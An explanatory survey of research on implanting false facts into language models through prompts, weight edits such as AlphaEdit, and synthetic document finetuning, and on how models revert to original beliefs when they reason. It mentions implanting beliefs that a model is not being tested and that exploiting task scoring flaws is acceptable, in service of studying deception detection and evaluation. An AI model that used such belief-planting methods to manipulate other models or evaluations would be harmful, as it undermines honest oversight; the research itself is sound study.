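# Reversion of implanted beliefs when language models reason at length

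## How facts are implanted and how belief in them is tested

Large language models get most of their knowledge of the world from their training text, but researchers can change single items of that knowledge afterwards. A common example is about baking cakes. Standard recipes and ordinary models give an oven temperature of about 350°F. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, further trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on thousands of machine-written documents in which bakers use 450°F and frozen butter. The model then gave the same advice when asked open questions about baking.

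Here 450°F is the *implanted fact*, the claim that researchers put into the model, and 350°F is the *reference fact*, the claim the model held before. Some models give the implanted fact in a quick answer but go back to the reference fact when they reason in writing first or when the claim comes up in another kind of text. This is called *reversion*, and how often it happens depends a good deal on how the researchers implanted the fact and how they ask about it.

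The main reason to implant a fact is to know what a model believes. Testing a lie detector for language models requires cases in which the model's belief is already clear, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such cases. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give the example of a model finetuned to claim that the sky is green, which is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might have learned the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

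Experimenters who implant a fact know what they implanted and what the model said before, but this doesn't establish what the model believes now. Smith and colleagues point out that determining a finetuned model's beliefs is much the same problem as determining any other model's.

Implanted facts also have practical uses. Wang and colleagues overwrote dangerous knowledge with harmless false information, so that a model tricked into explaining a Molotov cocktail described a jar of orange juice and baking soda. Other researchers want a model to believe, during a safety test, that nobody is testing it. An implanted fact would be of limited use for either purpose if the model stopped believing it after a little reasoning.

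### Prompts, edits and question-answer training

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces. A *prompt* is the text a model reads before it answers, and the *system prompt* is the part the developer places before the user's input. *Finetuning* changes the weights by training the model further on a much smaller body of text. Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often train *low-rank adapters* (LoRA) instead. These replace each weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices, and training changes only B and A. The rank is the number of columns in B. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, an adapter of rank 64 has about one million trainable numbers, while the matrix itself has 67 million.

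The easiest way to implant a fact is to write it into the system prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. To test this method fairly, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. One weakness of the method is that the model can identify where the fact came from. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that when the small model Qwen3-8B went along with a fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source.

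Researchers tried to train a model to act on a fact given in a tag as if it were the model's own knowledge. They finetuned it on documents about as many as 10,000 different false facts, with each document's fact in a tag at the top, and then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the rate at which the model did so with new facts rose from 0.09 to 0.86. However, the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rate was lower on facts from two public datasets.

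A *locate-and-edit method* changes selected weights to replace one stored association. ROME and MEMIT are early examples, and Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a successor of MEMIT. AlphaEdit takes a fact as a subject, an old object and a new object. For example, the subject could be the optimal temperature for baking cakes, with 350°F as the old object and 450°F as the new one.

1. A search through the model's layers (causal tracing) finds one that holds the existing association.
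2. At that layer, the method records the vector k that the subject produces, and a vector v that leads the model to give the new object.
3. It then computes a change Δ to a weight matrix W so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v, subject to ΔK₀ = 0. The columns of K₀ are vectors that unrelated text produces at the same place, here 20,000 samples from Wikipedia.

The condition on K₀ is meant to keep an edit about cakes from disturbing everything else. The procedure doesn't show the model how to use the new fact, and a fact with several parts is hard to fit into the format. Slocum and colleagues had to split each story into one-clause edits. The model couldn't connect a clause to the others if it had too little context, but too much context made the vector k represent the surrounding words as much as the subject.

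Researchers can also finetune a model on questions and answers about the fact. The training target may be the final answer alone (*answer-only supervision*) or written reasoning together with the answer (*reasoning-trace supervision*). *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) compares the two, partly on blatant counterfactuals such as Swedish being the official language of Japan. Slocum and colleagues instead used whole synthetic conversations in which the assistant insists on 450°F. In chat training, the model normally learns only from the assistant's side of a conversation. This implanted facts less well than training on documents, but training on both sides of the conversation worked as well as documents.

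### Synthetic document finetuning

The remaining method, *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), trains a model on many different texts that all take a fact for granted, much as the model first acquired its knowledge. Wang and colleagues describe the pipeline, which extends one from earlier experiments at Anthropic, and a set of tests for whether it works. The pipeline runs as follows.

1. The researchers supply a *universe context*, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the implanted fact is true, with background and consequences. They prepare a matching description for the reference fact, which they need later for the tests.
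2. They draw a list of key facts from the universe context.
3. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
4. The language model turns each type into specific ideas for documents.
5. It writes several drafts for each idea.
6. It criticises and rewrites each draft, which removes leftover placeholders and passages that contradict the universe context.
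7. The researchers finetune the target model on the finished documents as if they were ordinary training text, so that the model learns to predict each next word.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), for a total of 20 million tokens. Generating them with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost about $80 per fact. They usually trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, on one fact at a time, using adapters of rank 64. Implanting a fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and belief in the least plausible facts kept increasing with more documents.

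They also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and began every synthetic document with a short tag, which they left out of the training objective. Without these two measures, models brought up their new facts where they didn't belong. One model that had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug to a user who wanted advice on a career in healthcare policy.

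Wang and colleagues originally reported that the rewriting step helped a lot, but they added a correction in June 2025. A bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the drafts, and with the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly. Consistency seems to matter most. When Slocum and colleagues improved poor documents one feature at a time, closer agreement with the universe context and plainer statements of the fact both strengthened the implanted belief considerably, while realism mattered much less. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously synthetic, but training on them still changed its answers.

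The method has changed little since. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used the same Llama model and adapter rank and the same equal mix with ordinary text, but with about 56,000 documents and ten times as many tokens. The belief they implanted, that exploiting flaws in a task's scoring is compatible with good behaviour, was closer to an attitude than a fact.

### Plausibility classes

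Some false facts require a model to unlearn more than others do. Wang and colleagues sorted their false facts into three *plausibility classes*, and Slocum and colleagues added a fourth for subtle technical falsehoods.

| Class | Conflict with prior knowledge | Example of an implanted fact |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | None, because the event is later than the model's training data | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 |
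| Before the knowledge cutoff | Contradicts some training data, but nothing basic | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Contradicts basic science, history or common knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

These classes are rough. The egregious class includes both the cake fact, which a careless cook might believe, and the claim that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places. Slocum and colleagues found a finer measure, which is the probability that the original model gives to the false option in a multiple-choice question. Across their 24 facts, this probability accounted for around 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked on most tests. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1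 to 10 predicted much less.

High scores in the after-cutoff class don't necessarily show that training implanted a belief, because models that weren't trained on the false version sometimes chose it too. The researchers had picked newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so the false version often seemed more likely to a model that had no information about either version.

### The standard tests

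Wang and colleagues wrote the tests that most later work has reused. In the *open-ended* test, the model answers a plain question on the subject, such as how to bake a vanilla cake, in its own words. One *multiple-choice* test has two options, the implanted fact and the reference fact. Another has four options and may omit the reference fact, so it measures whether the model has learned the implanted fact more than whether the model prefers that fact. In the *side-by-side comparison*, the model reads the false and true universe contexts and reasons about which is more likely to be true. Wang and colleagues named this test Generative Distinguish, and Slocum and colleagues renamed it Context Comparison.

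Free-form answers need marking, and a second language model, the *judge*, does it. The judge receives the two accounts, the question and the answer, and decides which account the answer fits. It can also return "ambiguous", for answers that are vague or could fit either account, or that contain invented details found in neither. The researchers discard those answers. The score is therefore

implanted-fact answers ÷ (implanted-fact answers + reference-fact answers).

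This convention can inflate the score of a hesitant model. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 40 fit the implanted fact, 10 fit the reference fact and 50 are ambiguous. The score is 80%, although the model clearly asserted the implanted fact less than half the time. The score leaves out refusals in a similar way. On questions about recent events, the finetuned models declined to answer about 20% of the time and the unmodified models about 50%, usually because they treated the event as later than their training data.

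The side-by-side comparison is the hardest of these tests to pass, and in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, scores on it fell steadily as the facts became less plausible. Its results can also contradict those of the other tests. After training on the inverse cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem but picked out the true law when shown both. Wang and colleagues loosely define belief as behaving consistently with a fact across a wide range of contexts, and by that standard this result shows at best a partial belief. Because the definition considers only behaviour, a model that goes along with a false premise without believing it could meet much of the definition.

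### Direct answers and chains of thought

Wang and colleagues note that their tests differ in whether the question raises the possibility that the fact is false and in whether the model is allowed to reason before it answers.

A *direct answer* is one that a language model gives without writing any reasoning first, while a *chain of thought* is reasoning that it writes out before its final answer. The model produces text one token at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next token. If it writes in its chain of thought that most recipes call for 350°F, that sentence can influence the temperature it gives in its final answer.

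Most chat models will write a chain of thought if the prompt asks for one. *Reasoning models* are trained to write a long one by default. In some of them, including the Qwen3 family that Slocum and colleagues used, users can switch the reasoning off, so experimenters can test the same weights on the same question with and without reasoning.

Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that their models were better at recovering the true fact when they could reason about their beliefs, and expected real deployments to involve a lot of reasoning. Slocum and colleagues later found that longer reasoning made little difference to belief in facts implanted by SDF. Scoring rules complicate such comparisons. Sutradhar and Roger's judge reads the chain of thought as well as the answer, and it fails a response if the model writes anywhere in it that the fact came from its prompt, even when the final answer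 is the implanted one, 450°F.

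## What counts as reversion

A model reverts on a fact if, with the same weights, it gives the implanted fact in a direct answer but the reference fact after reasoning or in another context. For example, a model has reverted if it answers 450°F at once and 350°F after a page of reasoning. Answering 350°F both times doesn't count as reversion, because the model never gave the implanted fact.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, formally define a version of this that they call superficial editing. Let f′ be the edited model, x a plain question about the fact, o the old answer and o\* the new one. The edit is superficial if

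f′(x) = o\* and f′(a ⊕ x) = o,

where a is some text placed before the question. In their example, an edited Llama model completes "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump, but goes back to Joe Biden if the text first asks whether Joe Biden is the president. Their other prefixes repeat the old answer or give its Wikipedia summary. When the model reasons, the added text is its own chain of thought, which comes after the question.

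When the prompt began with the Wikipedia summary, a model edited with AlphaEdit gave the old answer in 73% of test cases. This figure doesn't estimate how often edits fail in general, because the researchers built the test set by keeping cases that met their definition.

### Where the change can happen

A model has reverted between modes if it answers a question with the implanted fact when reasoning is off and with the reference fact when reasoning is on.

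A model can also change its position within one chain of thought. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* describes a Qwen3-32B model that had learned that the official language of Japan is Swedish. When asked for the official language of the country where the author of the manga *Naruto* is a citizen, the model worked out that the country was Japan and wrote that the answer should be Swedish. It then wrote that in reality the language is Japanese, and answered Japanese.

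Counting such changes of position can miss reversion between modes. If the chain of thought starts from 350°F and stays there, the model never changes its position in writing, although its direct answer would have been 450°F. Slocum and colleagues found that changes of position were rare, but they also had to compare final answers at different lengths of reasoning.

Finally, a model's answer can depend on the task's format. Slocum and colleagues' Llama model used the inverse cube law in physics problems but rejected it when it had to criticise a text containing it. Claude 3.5 Haiku also used the law in physics problems and rejected it elsewhere. Such changes may not involve reasoning. The side-by-side comparison is harder to interpret because it both shows the model the true account and asks it to reason. To separate these effects, Slocum and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning both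 in that test and on open questions.

### Results that look like reversion

After reasoning, a model can fail to give the implanted fact for at least five reasons other than reversion, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish these failures from reversion. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* contains examples of all five.

A model that fails to give a new fact may never have learned it. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B on reasoning by a teacher model that had received the new facts as bare statements, without a background story. The trained model gave the new fact in only 10.5% of its answers to direct questions. The researchers attribute this to a failure to learn, but they tested this version only with reasoning on, so the figure alone doesn't rule out reversion. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the model learned the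 fact, because the answer may depend on the question's exact wording. On a set of realistic updates, a model edited with ROME and tested without reasoning gave the new fact for 90% of the original questions but only 38% of rephrased ones.

Some models can state an implanted fact but can't combine it with others. Researchers measure this ability as *portability*, the share of questions a model answers correctly when the implanted fact is one step towards the answer. One model had learned that Robert Sterling was the chief executive of McDonald's and that Nathaniel Thorne was the US president. When asked who led the country of the fast food company that Sterling ran, the model recalled Sterling's job but then said he was also the president. The model failed to combine two implanted facts, but it didn't revert to a reference fact.

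Another model had learned that Cassandra Vane was the mayor of New York, and named Vane when asked directly. When asked who headed the government of the place where the publisher Grove Press has its headquarters, the model identified the place as New York but named the real mayor it remembered, Eric Adams. This does count as reversion in a new context, because the model got the other step right and then used the reference fact. A portability score would count both the Sterling and Adams answers as errors.

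Later training can also erase an implanted fact. When the researchers made their edits in five batches and retested the earlier ones after each new batch, success on those earlier edits fell slightly for most methods. With one method, ICE, success on earlier batches of counterfactual edits fell from 79% after the second batch to 74% after the fifth, with reasoning off. Forgetting would look like reversion if the direct answer was collected before such training and the reasoned answer after it.

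Reasoning can also lead a model to a third answer that matches neither the implanted fact nor the reference fact. One model had learned that Estonia's head of state was Marek Lepp, a made-up person, rather than Alar Karis, the real president. In its chain of thought, it recalled Lepp but decided that someone called Kadri Sikk had taken over in 2021, so it answered Kadri Sikk.

Xie and colleagues measure both how often the model outputs the old answer and how often it gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one, which helps to find such cases. For AlphaEdit, with the old answer repeated before the question, the rates were 68% and 72%. In the 4% of cases that make up the difference, the old answer was more likely than the new one but the model produced something else.

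A model may also give the implanted fact but attribute it to a prompt or to fiction. The model that named Cassandra Vane wrote in its chain of thought that the user had supplied this information, though no user had, and that it should use it even if it was "hypothetical or fictional". It had picked up this habit from its teacher, whose reasoning often expressed doubt about the bare facts in its prompt. Its final answer was still the implanted fact, so it hadn't reverted on that question, but it hardly treated the fact as its own knowledge. It makes sense to record the answer and its attribution separately, as Sutradhar and Roger do by reporting how often a model acts on a fact and how often it does so without naming the prompt as the source.

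### Why totals aren't enough

The *reversion gap* is the rate at which a model asserts implanted facts in direct answers minus the rate after reasoning. It is easy to calculate from two totals, but it doesn't give the number of facts that reverted.

Suppose researchers implant 100 facts, and the model asserts 95 of them in direct answers and 40 after reasoning, a gap of 55 percentage points. If all 40 were among the original 95, the model lost 55 facts. But the 40 could include all five facts it didn't assert directly, in which case it kept only 35 of the 95 and lost 60. The model therefore lost between 55 and 60 facts.

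Not all of these need be reversions. Suppose that 45 of the 100 answers after reasoning give the reference fact, and the other 15 give some third answer or are unclear. Up to five of the 45 could be facts that the model never asserted directly, so between 40 and 45 facts truly reverted. In general, if the model asserts d of N facts directly and gives the reference fact for r of them after reasoning, the number of reversions lies between

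max(0, d + r − N) and min(d, r).

These bounds are narrow only because almost all the direct answers gave the implanted fact. If only 60 direct answers had given it, the number of reversions could be anywhere from 5 to 45.

Recording both answers for each fact removes the uncertainty. The invented table below is one of several that fit the totals in the example.

| Answer after reasoning | Asserted directly | Not asserted directly | Total |
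|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted fact | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Reference fact | 43 | 2 | 45 |
| Third answer or unclear | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

In this version the model lost 57 facts and reverted on 43 of them. Researchers should report results fact by fact, or at least publish the cross-table.

### How discarded answers bias the rate

The usual scoring rule, which leaves out ambiguous answers, also makes the loss of implanted facts look smaller and the return of reference facts look more common. If it dropped all 15 answers in the bottom row, 40 of the remaining 85 reasoned answers, or 47%, would give the implanted fact. Assuming that the other five direct answers gave the reference fact, the gap between direct and reasoned answers would shrink from 55 points to 48. The share of reasoned answers with the reference fact would rise from 45% to 53%.

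The gap can shrink much further if reasoning mostly makes the model's answers ambiguous. If 40 answers after reasoning stated the implanted fact, 5 stated the reference fact and 55 were ambiguous, the score would be 89% and the gap only 6 points.

Comparisons between formats have a similar problem. Slocum and colleagues told the judge to choose "ambiguous" when in doubt on practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but gave it no such default for open questions. A difference between the two scores could so come partly from how many answers the judge excluded. Reporting every count as a share of all questions, and listing refusals and ambiguous answers separately, would avoid this.

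### Controls

Even a fact-by-fact record can mislead if the model would have changed its answers anyway. A sound test needs five controls.

- The unedited model should answer the same questions with reasoning on. If it doesn't reliably give the reference fact, there is nothing clear for the edited model to revert to. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* comes close to this control by screening its counterfactual dataset before editing. The researchers removed facts that either test model already had in the new version, and questions that either model couldn't answer from its original knowledge. They also removed edits that they considered nonsensical, such as a US capital called Harrisville, so their results may not carry over to the most implausible facts.

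- Some of the implanted facts should be true. If true facts taught in the same way also disappear under reasoning, the cause may be the training method and not the conflict with prior knowledge. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts alongside 20 false ones for a similar reason, when they studied whether a model's internal activations separate true statements from false ones. For a test of reversion, the true facts should be new to the model, since it could answer questions about familiar ones without the training.

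- The model should also answer questions about ordinary knowledge under the same reasoning prompt. Slocum and colleagues told their models to think critically about how reliable their knowledge was, and an instruction like this could make a model doubt true facts too. A model edited with AlphaEdit shows why the control is useful. On the set of realistic updates, its accuracy on neighbouring facts that nobody had edited rose from 86% to 92% with reasoning, while it gave far fewer of the implanted facts. Reasoning hadn't simply made it worse at recalling things.

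- Each question needs several samples, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model gives the implanted fact 70% of the time and the reference fact 30% of the time, with or without reasoning. With one sample in each mode, 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of facts would seem to revert, although reasoning has no effect at all. Comparing two direct answers with each other shows how much change to expect from chance. The random sampling should also use the same settings in both modes. The Qwen3 experiments with background stories used slightly different ones, including a temperature (the setting for randomness) of 0.7 for direct answers and 0.6 for reasoning.

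- Someone has to check that the model really reasoned. In the same experiments, ordinary finetuning on short answers seemed almost immune to reversion, with success on counterfactual edits going from 100% without reasoning to 99% with it. But these models often failed to produce an extended chain of thought even in reasoning mode. In one case the model opened its reasoning section, closed it again without writing anything, and gave the name it had learned.

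## Edited facts lost under chain-of-thought reasoning

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* compares seven editing methods, including finetuning on short answers, with and without a chain of thought. With most of the other six, the model lost many of the implanted facts when it reasoned. The researchers edited Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning they could switch on or off, and Llama 3.1 70B, a chat model that reasons step by step only when prompted to.

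The researchers used two main sets of facts. MQuAKE-CF, the counterfactual set, had 341 edits after screening, including one that makes Martin Luther King a citizen of Vietnam. FictBio had 38 realistic updates, such as a new prime minister or a company moving its headquarters. The people in these updates have invented names, so neither model had prior information about them. The researchers implanted all the facts in a set together and averaged the results over three runs. They measured edit success with one direct question per fact, and portability with multi-step questions, 756 for MQuAKE-CF and 1,080 for FictBio.

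### Losses after direct edits

The table shows Qwen3's edit success on MQuAKE-CF. The first three methods use locate-and-edit. ICE finetunes the model on text it wrote with the new fact in its prompt.

| Method | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0% | 24.7% |
| MEMIT | 93.2% | 28.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 35.5% |
| ICE | 77.4% | 27.7% |
| Finetuning on short answers | 100% | 99.3% |

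AlphaEdit's reversion gap is 62 percentage points. Almost all of its direct answers gave the new fact, so the model must have lost between 62% and 65% of the edited facts when it reasoned. The totals don't show how many of these answers returned to the reference fact and how many changed to a third answer. On Llama 3.1, accuracy on neighbouring facts rose by about four points with reasoning for each of the three locate-and-edit methods, which suggests that the models moved back towards their old knowledge.

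The realistic updates did worse than the implausible ones, so implausibility can't be the main reason for these losses. On Llama 3.1, reasoning reduced AlphaEdit's success from 98% to 61% on MQuAKE-CF and to 49% on FictBio. ROME and MEMIT also had larger drops on FictBio. Qwen3 showed the same pattern when the researchers made the edits in five batches. After the first batch, AlphaEdit's success was 100% on both sets when the model answered directly, but 41% on MQuAKE-CF and 24% on FictBio when it reasoned first.

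The number of edits had little effect on the share that survived reasoning. With only the first batch of MQuAKE-CF edits in place, AlphaEdit kept 41% of them under reasoning, compared with 35.5% when the researchers made all the edits at once.

A third dataset, ReCoE, has 3,263 new facts and questions that involve operations such as counting, sorting or subtracting. After AlphaEdit, Llama's average accuracy on these questions fell from 43% to 24% when it reasoned in writing, even though writing out the steps should help with them.

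### Why finetuning on short answers seems immune

The 99.3% in the last row mostly measures direct answers again, because the training examples go straight from a question to a name and the finetuned models usually do the same. In at least one case where such a model did reason, it reverted to the original fact. The researchers had implanted two facts, that William Shakespeare wrote *Doctor Faustus* and that Shakespeare was mainly a businessman. When they asked Qwen3 for the main job of the play's creator, it began with Shakespeare, then switched to Christopher Marlowe as the playwright and gave Marlowe's name as its answer. One example doesn't show how often this happens. A better test would start the chain of thought for the model, so that it couldn't skip the reasoning, and then count how many answers kept the edit.

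This kind of finetuning also damaged the models' knowledge of neighbouring facts. Llama 3.1 answered 97% of questions about those facts correctly before editing, but only 15% after finetuning on MQuAKE-CF. The models had memorised a reply to one question and could do little else with the edited fact. Portability on Qwen3 was 24% without reasoning and 27% with it.

With the researchers' own training method, described below, Llama lost 14 points of edit success on MQuAKE-CF when reasoning, and Qwen3 lost 26. The researchers suggest that the length of the reasoning matters here too, because Llama's shorter chains of thought give it fewer chances to recall the old fact. But they found no clear relation between length and performance among the methods that left the models able to reason, and the two models differ in many other ways.

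### Training a model to reason with the new fact

The researchers think editing fails because it teaches a model to repeat a fact without requiring the model to use it. Their own method makes the fact a necessary step in answering other questions.

1. Google's Gemini 3 turns each new fact into a short news story that explains how it came about. For the claim that baseball comes from Japan, archaeologists have found Japanese rulebooks from 1630.
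2. The model that is going to learn the fact writes questions that need it as a middle step. If Robert Sterling is the new chief executive of McDonald's, one question asks for the slogan of the company Sterling leads. An automatic filter removes questions that don't depend on the new fact.
3. A copy of the unedited model, the *teacher*, answers these questions with the story in its prompt.
4. A second copy, the *student*, learns to give the same responses, usually without seeing the story.

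If c is the story, q the question and r the response, training minimises

D_KL( p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q) ).

Here θ is the teacher's fixed weights, and θ′ is the same weights plus a trainable low-rank adapter. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case as the average of log p_θ(r | c, q) − log p_θ′(r | q) over responses drawn from the teacher. It is zero only if the student, without the story, gives every response the same probability as the teacher does with the story. The student can approach zero only by storing the story's content in its adapter. In practice, the researchers showed the student the story in a random 10% of cases, which worked slightly better overall than never showing it.

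A comparison model received the same training, but on rephrased direct questions instead of multi-step ones. When Qwen3 answered without reasoning, its portability on MQuAKE-CF was 89% after training on multi-step questions, 36% after training on direct questions and 18% after AlphaEdit.

Reasoning could even help on realistic facts. FictBio includes 32 questions that each require two or three new facts, and Qwen3 answered 72% of them correctly without reasoning and 99% with it.

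### Answer-only and reasoning-trace supervision

The researchers trained Qwen3 on the teacher's responses, both with and without the teacher's reasoning. They repeated the training after giving the teacher the new fact as a one-line statement instead of a story. The table shows the results on MQuAKE-CF after training on multi-step questions. For the models trained on reasoning traces, the researchers ran the tests only with reasoning turned on.

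| Teacher saw | Student learned from | Edit success without reasoning | Edit success with reasoning | Portability with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Answers only | 98.6% | 72.3% | 43.6% |
| Story | Reasoning traces | – | 97.9% | 83.0% |
| Bare fact | Answers only | 98.0% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| Bare fact | Reasoning traces | – | 2.2% | 4.0% |

When the model was trained on stories with answer-only supervision, reasoning cut its portability from 89.0% to 43.6%. The model trained on direct questions reached 41.8%, so reasoning removed nearly all the benefit of training on multi-step questions. When the training targets were reasoning traces, the model kept the implanted facts while reasoning and could usually build on them.

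One answer-only failure concerns Harry Kendall Thaw, an American whose real wife was Evelyn Nesbit. The researchers had implanted the beliefs that Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, an Indian film director, and that Bhardwaj was a citizen of Jamaica. When asked for the citizenship of Thaw's partner, the model recalled both facts and arrived at Jamaica. It then called the marriage "fictional", recalled Nesbit and answered the United States. The model had stored the implanted facts and could combine them, but it abandoned them when it compared them with what it already knew.

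The researchers' explanation is that answer-only supervision teaches the model to get from question to answer, but not what to do when a conflicting memory comes up in its written reasoning. A simpler factor, a mismatch in format, may also contribute. The answer-only model was trained with an empty reasoning section and tested with a full one, while the other model was trained and tested in the same format. The mismatch can't cause the loss on its own, because it was also present with FictBio, where the answer-only model still gave 98% of the facts when reasoning.

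On FictBio, answer-only supervision worked better. When the models reasoned before answering, those trained only on answers scored 94% on portability, against 90% for those trained on reasoning traces, and 99% against 58% on questions that combine several new facts. The models trained on traces sometimes reproduced irrelevant steps from their training. One was asked to name the head of state of British journalist Johann Hari's country, and the implanted answer was King Sebastian I. Its reasoning brought up a news story about Austria's president, raised the possibility that the user had included the story as a test, and ended with King Charles III. This could count as reversion by the definition used so far, but the reasoning never mentioned the implanted king, so the model didn't consider and reject that fact.

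It's also unclear whether the models that kept their facts treated them as their own knowledge. In several published examples, they refer to news articles they were never shown. One model answered the *Doctor Faustus* question correctly by citing the *Globe and Mail* for Shakespeare's authorship and a *Wall Street Journal* review for the business career. The teacher had been told in its prompt that the news replaced all earlier information, and the student seems to have learned to reason as if it had been given such an article.

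### Stories and bare facts

Bare facts did far worse than stories under reasoning, although both gave about 98% edit success in direct answers. When the training data includes reasoning traces, the traces show at least part of the cause. Given the single line that Martin Luther King was a citizen of Vietnam, the teacher first wrote that King was American and that the line conflicted with its knowledge. It then followed the line because the user had said to prioritize it, and answered that the capital of King's country was Hanoi. In other traces, the teacher called the new fact a fictional scenario or wrote that it might not be true in real life.

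A student that learns from such text also learns that the old fact is the real one and that the new one holds when a user insists on it. No user insists on it in the test, so the student answers from its old knowledge. Training on direct questions didn't solve this. A student trained that way gave the new fact in 3.9% of cases on MQuAKE-CF. On FictBio, it gave the new fact for 75% of direct questions but answered only 1.2% of multi-step questions correctly.

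Sceptical traces can't explain the answer-only results, because those students never saw the teacher's written doubts. With bare facts, their edit success still fell from 98% to 14% under reasoning. The contrast between bare facts and stories also appears in Llama 3.1, where reasoning reduced edit success under answer-only supervision from 97% to 21% with bare facts, but only from nearly 100% to 86% with stories. The stories must therefore do more than make the teacher less sceptical, perhaps by giving reasons for the fact and connecting it with other things the model knows. Even with stories, the teacher sometimes hedged. In one trace based on a story about a new head of Google, it noted that Sundar Pichai was the chief executive according to its training data.

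Unedited Qwen3 could usually reason from these counterfactuals when the researchers put the necessary facts into the prompt. It gave the new fact for 98.8% of direct questions and answered 93.5% of multi-step questions correctly. So a model can reason from a false premise in its prompt and still reject the same claim when recalling it from its own weights.

### Edits to a distilled reasoning model

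In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) also found weak results for edits to a reasoning model, although they didn't switch its reasoning off for comparison. They edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They let the edited model write freely and had another language model judge the answers.

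Before editing, the model gave the new answer to 3% of the questions in ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions. After a single edit, it gave the new answer to 36% with ROME and 43% with AlphaEdit. With SCR, a method that retrieves the new fact and adds it to the prompt without changing the weights, it did so for 85%.

Ren and colleagues describe individual cases in which an edited model produced the correct next word but then went back to outdated knowledge in its reasoning. One would expect this when the editing method optimises the words right after a question but the model writes a long text before its final answer. In other cases the model invented a plausible explanation to keep its reasoning coherent, or lost track of the question. Not all of these failures are reversion, and the researchers don't report how common each kind was.

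Sequential edits are harder to interpret because many of them broke the model. When the researchers applied the whole series of edits one after another, ROME's success rate fell to 1%. After 100 edits with ROME, the model's accuracy on mathematics problems was also close to zero, so we can't say it had returned to an old belief.

AlphaEdit barely affected performance on mathematics, so its results are more informative. After the full series of edits, the reasoning model gave 46% of the new answers, compared with 69% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. Reasoning may explain the difference, but the two models were also trained differently. Comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off, as in the Qwen3 experiments, would test this more directly.

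### Scores that hide a rejected edit

Many earlier studies of editing missed such failures because their tests never let the model reason. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, examine a common measure, *teacher-forcing accuracy*, on models that take both images and text. The test gives the model the question together with the first part of the target answer, and checks whether the next token of the target is the most likely one. For a target y₁, …, y_T and a question x, the score is

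(1/T) Σₜ 1[ argmax_y p(y | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = yₜ ].

The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. If the implanted answer is "Brasenose College", the model is given "Brasenose" and must predict the next token, and even an unedited model might well predict "College". Most importantly, the model never writes a chain of thought, so it cannot reject the edit while reasoning.

In one of their examples, the model processes a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, after an edit meant to make it identify the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. Its teacher-forced score is nearly perfect, but when it generates text freely, it recognises the library, rejects the edit in its chain of thought and gives the original answer.

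Huang and colleagues propose several measures that take the whole response into account.

- *Format rate* is the share of responses with a properly marked reasoning section and answer.
- *Grounded success* requires the new answer and also a chain of thought that bases the answer on the implanted fact. A language model judges this.
- *Edit independence* requires that an unrelated edit affects neither the reasoning nor the answer.
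- For multi-step questions, two further rates record whether the model used the implanted fact as a middle step or went by the image instead.

A test on 200 samples compared teacher-forcing accuracy with grounded success for six editing methods. The two measures differed by 5.5 to 99 percentage points on Vision-R1, a reasoning model, and by less than 23 points on LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't write a chain of thought.

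Grounded success is stricter than the measures of reversion used so far. A model scores zero if it gives the implanted answer without mentioning the fact. People rarely cite a source for things they know, so the measure suits facts in a prompt better than facts in the weights. Some results are also hard to reconcile. After ordinary finetuning, none of Vision-R1's responses had a valid format, but 69% still counted as grounded successes when the image was compatible with the edit.

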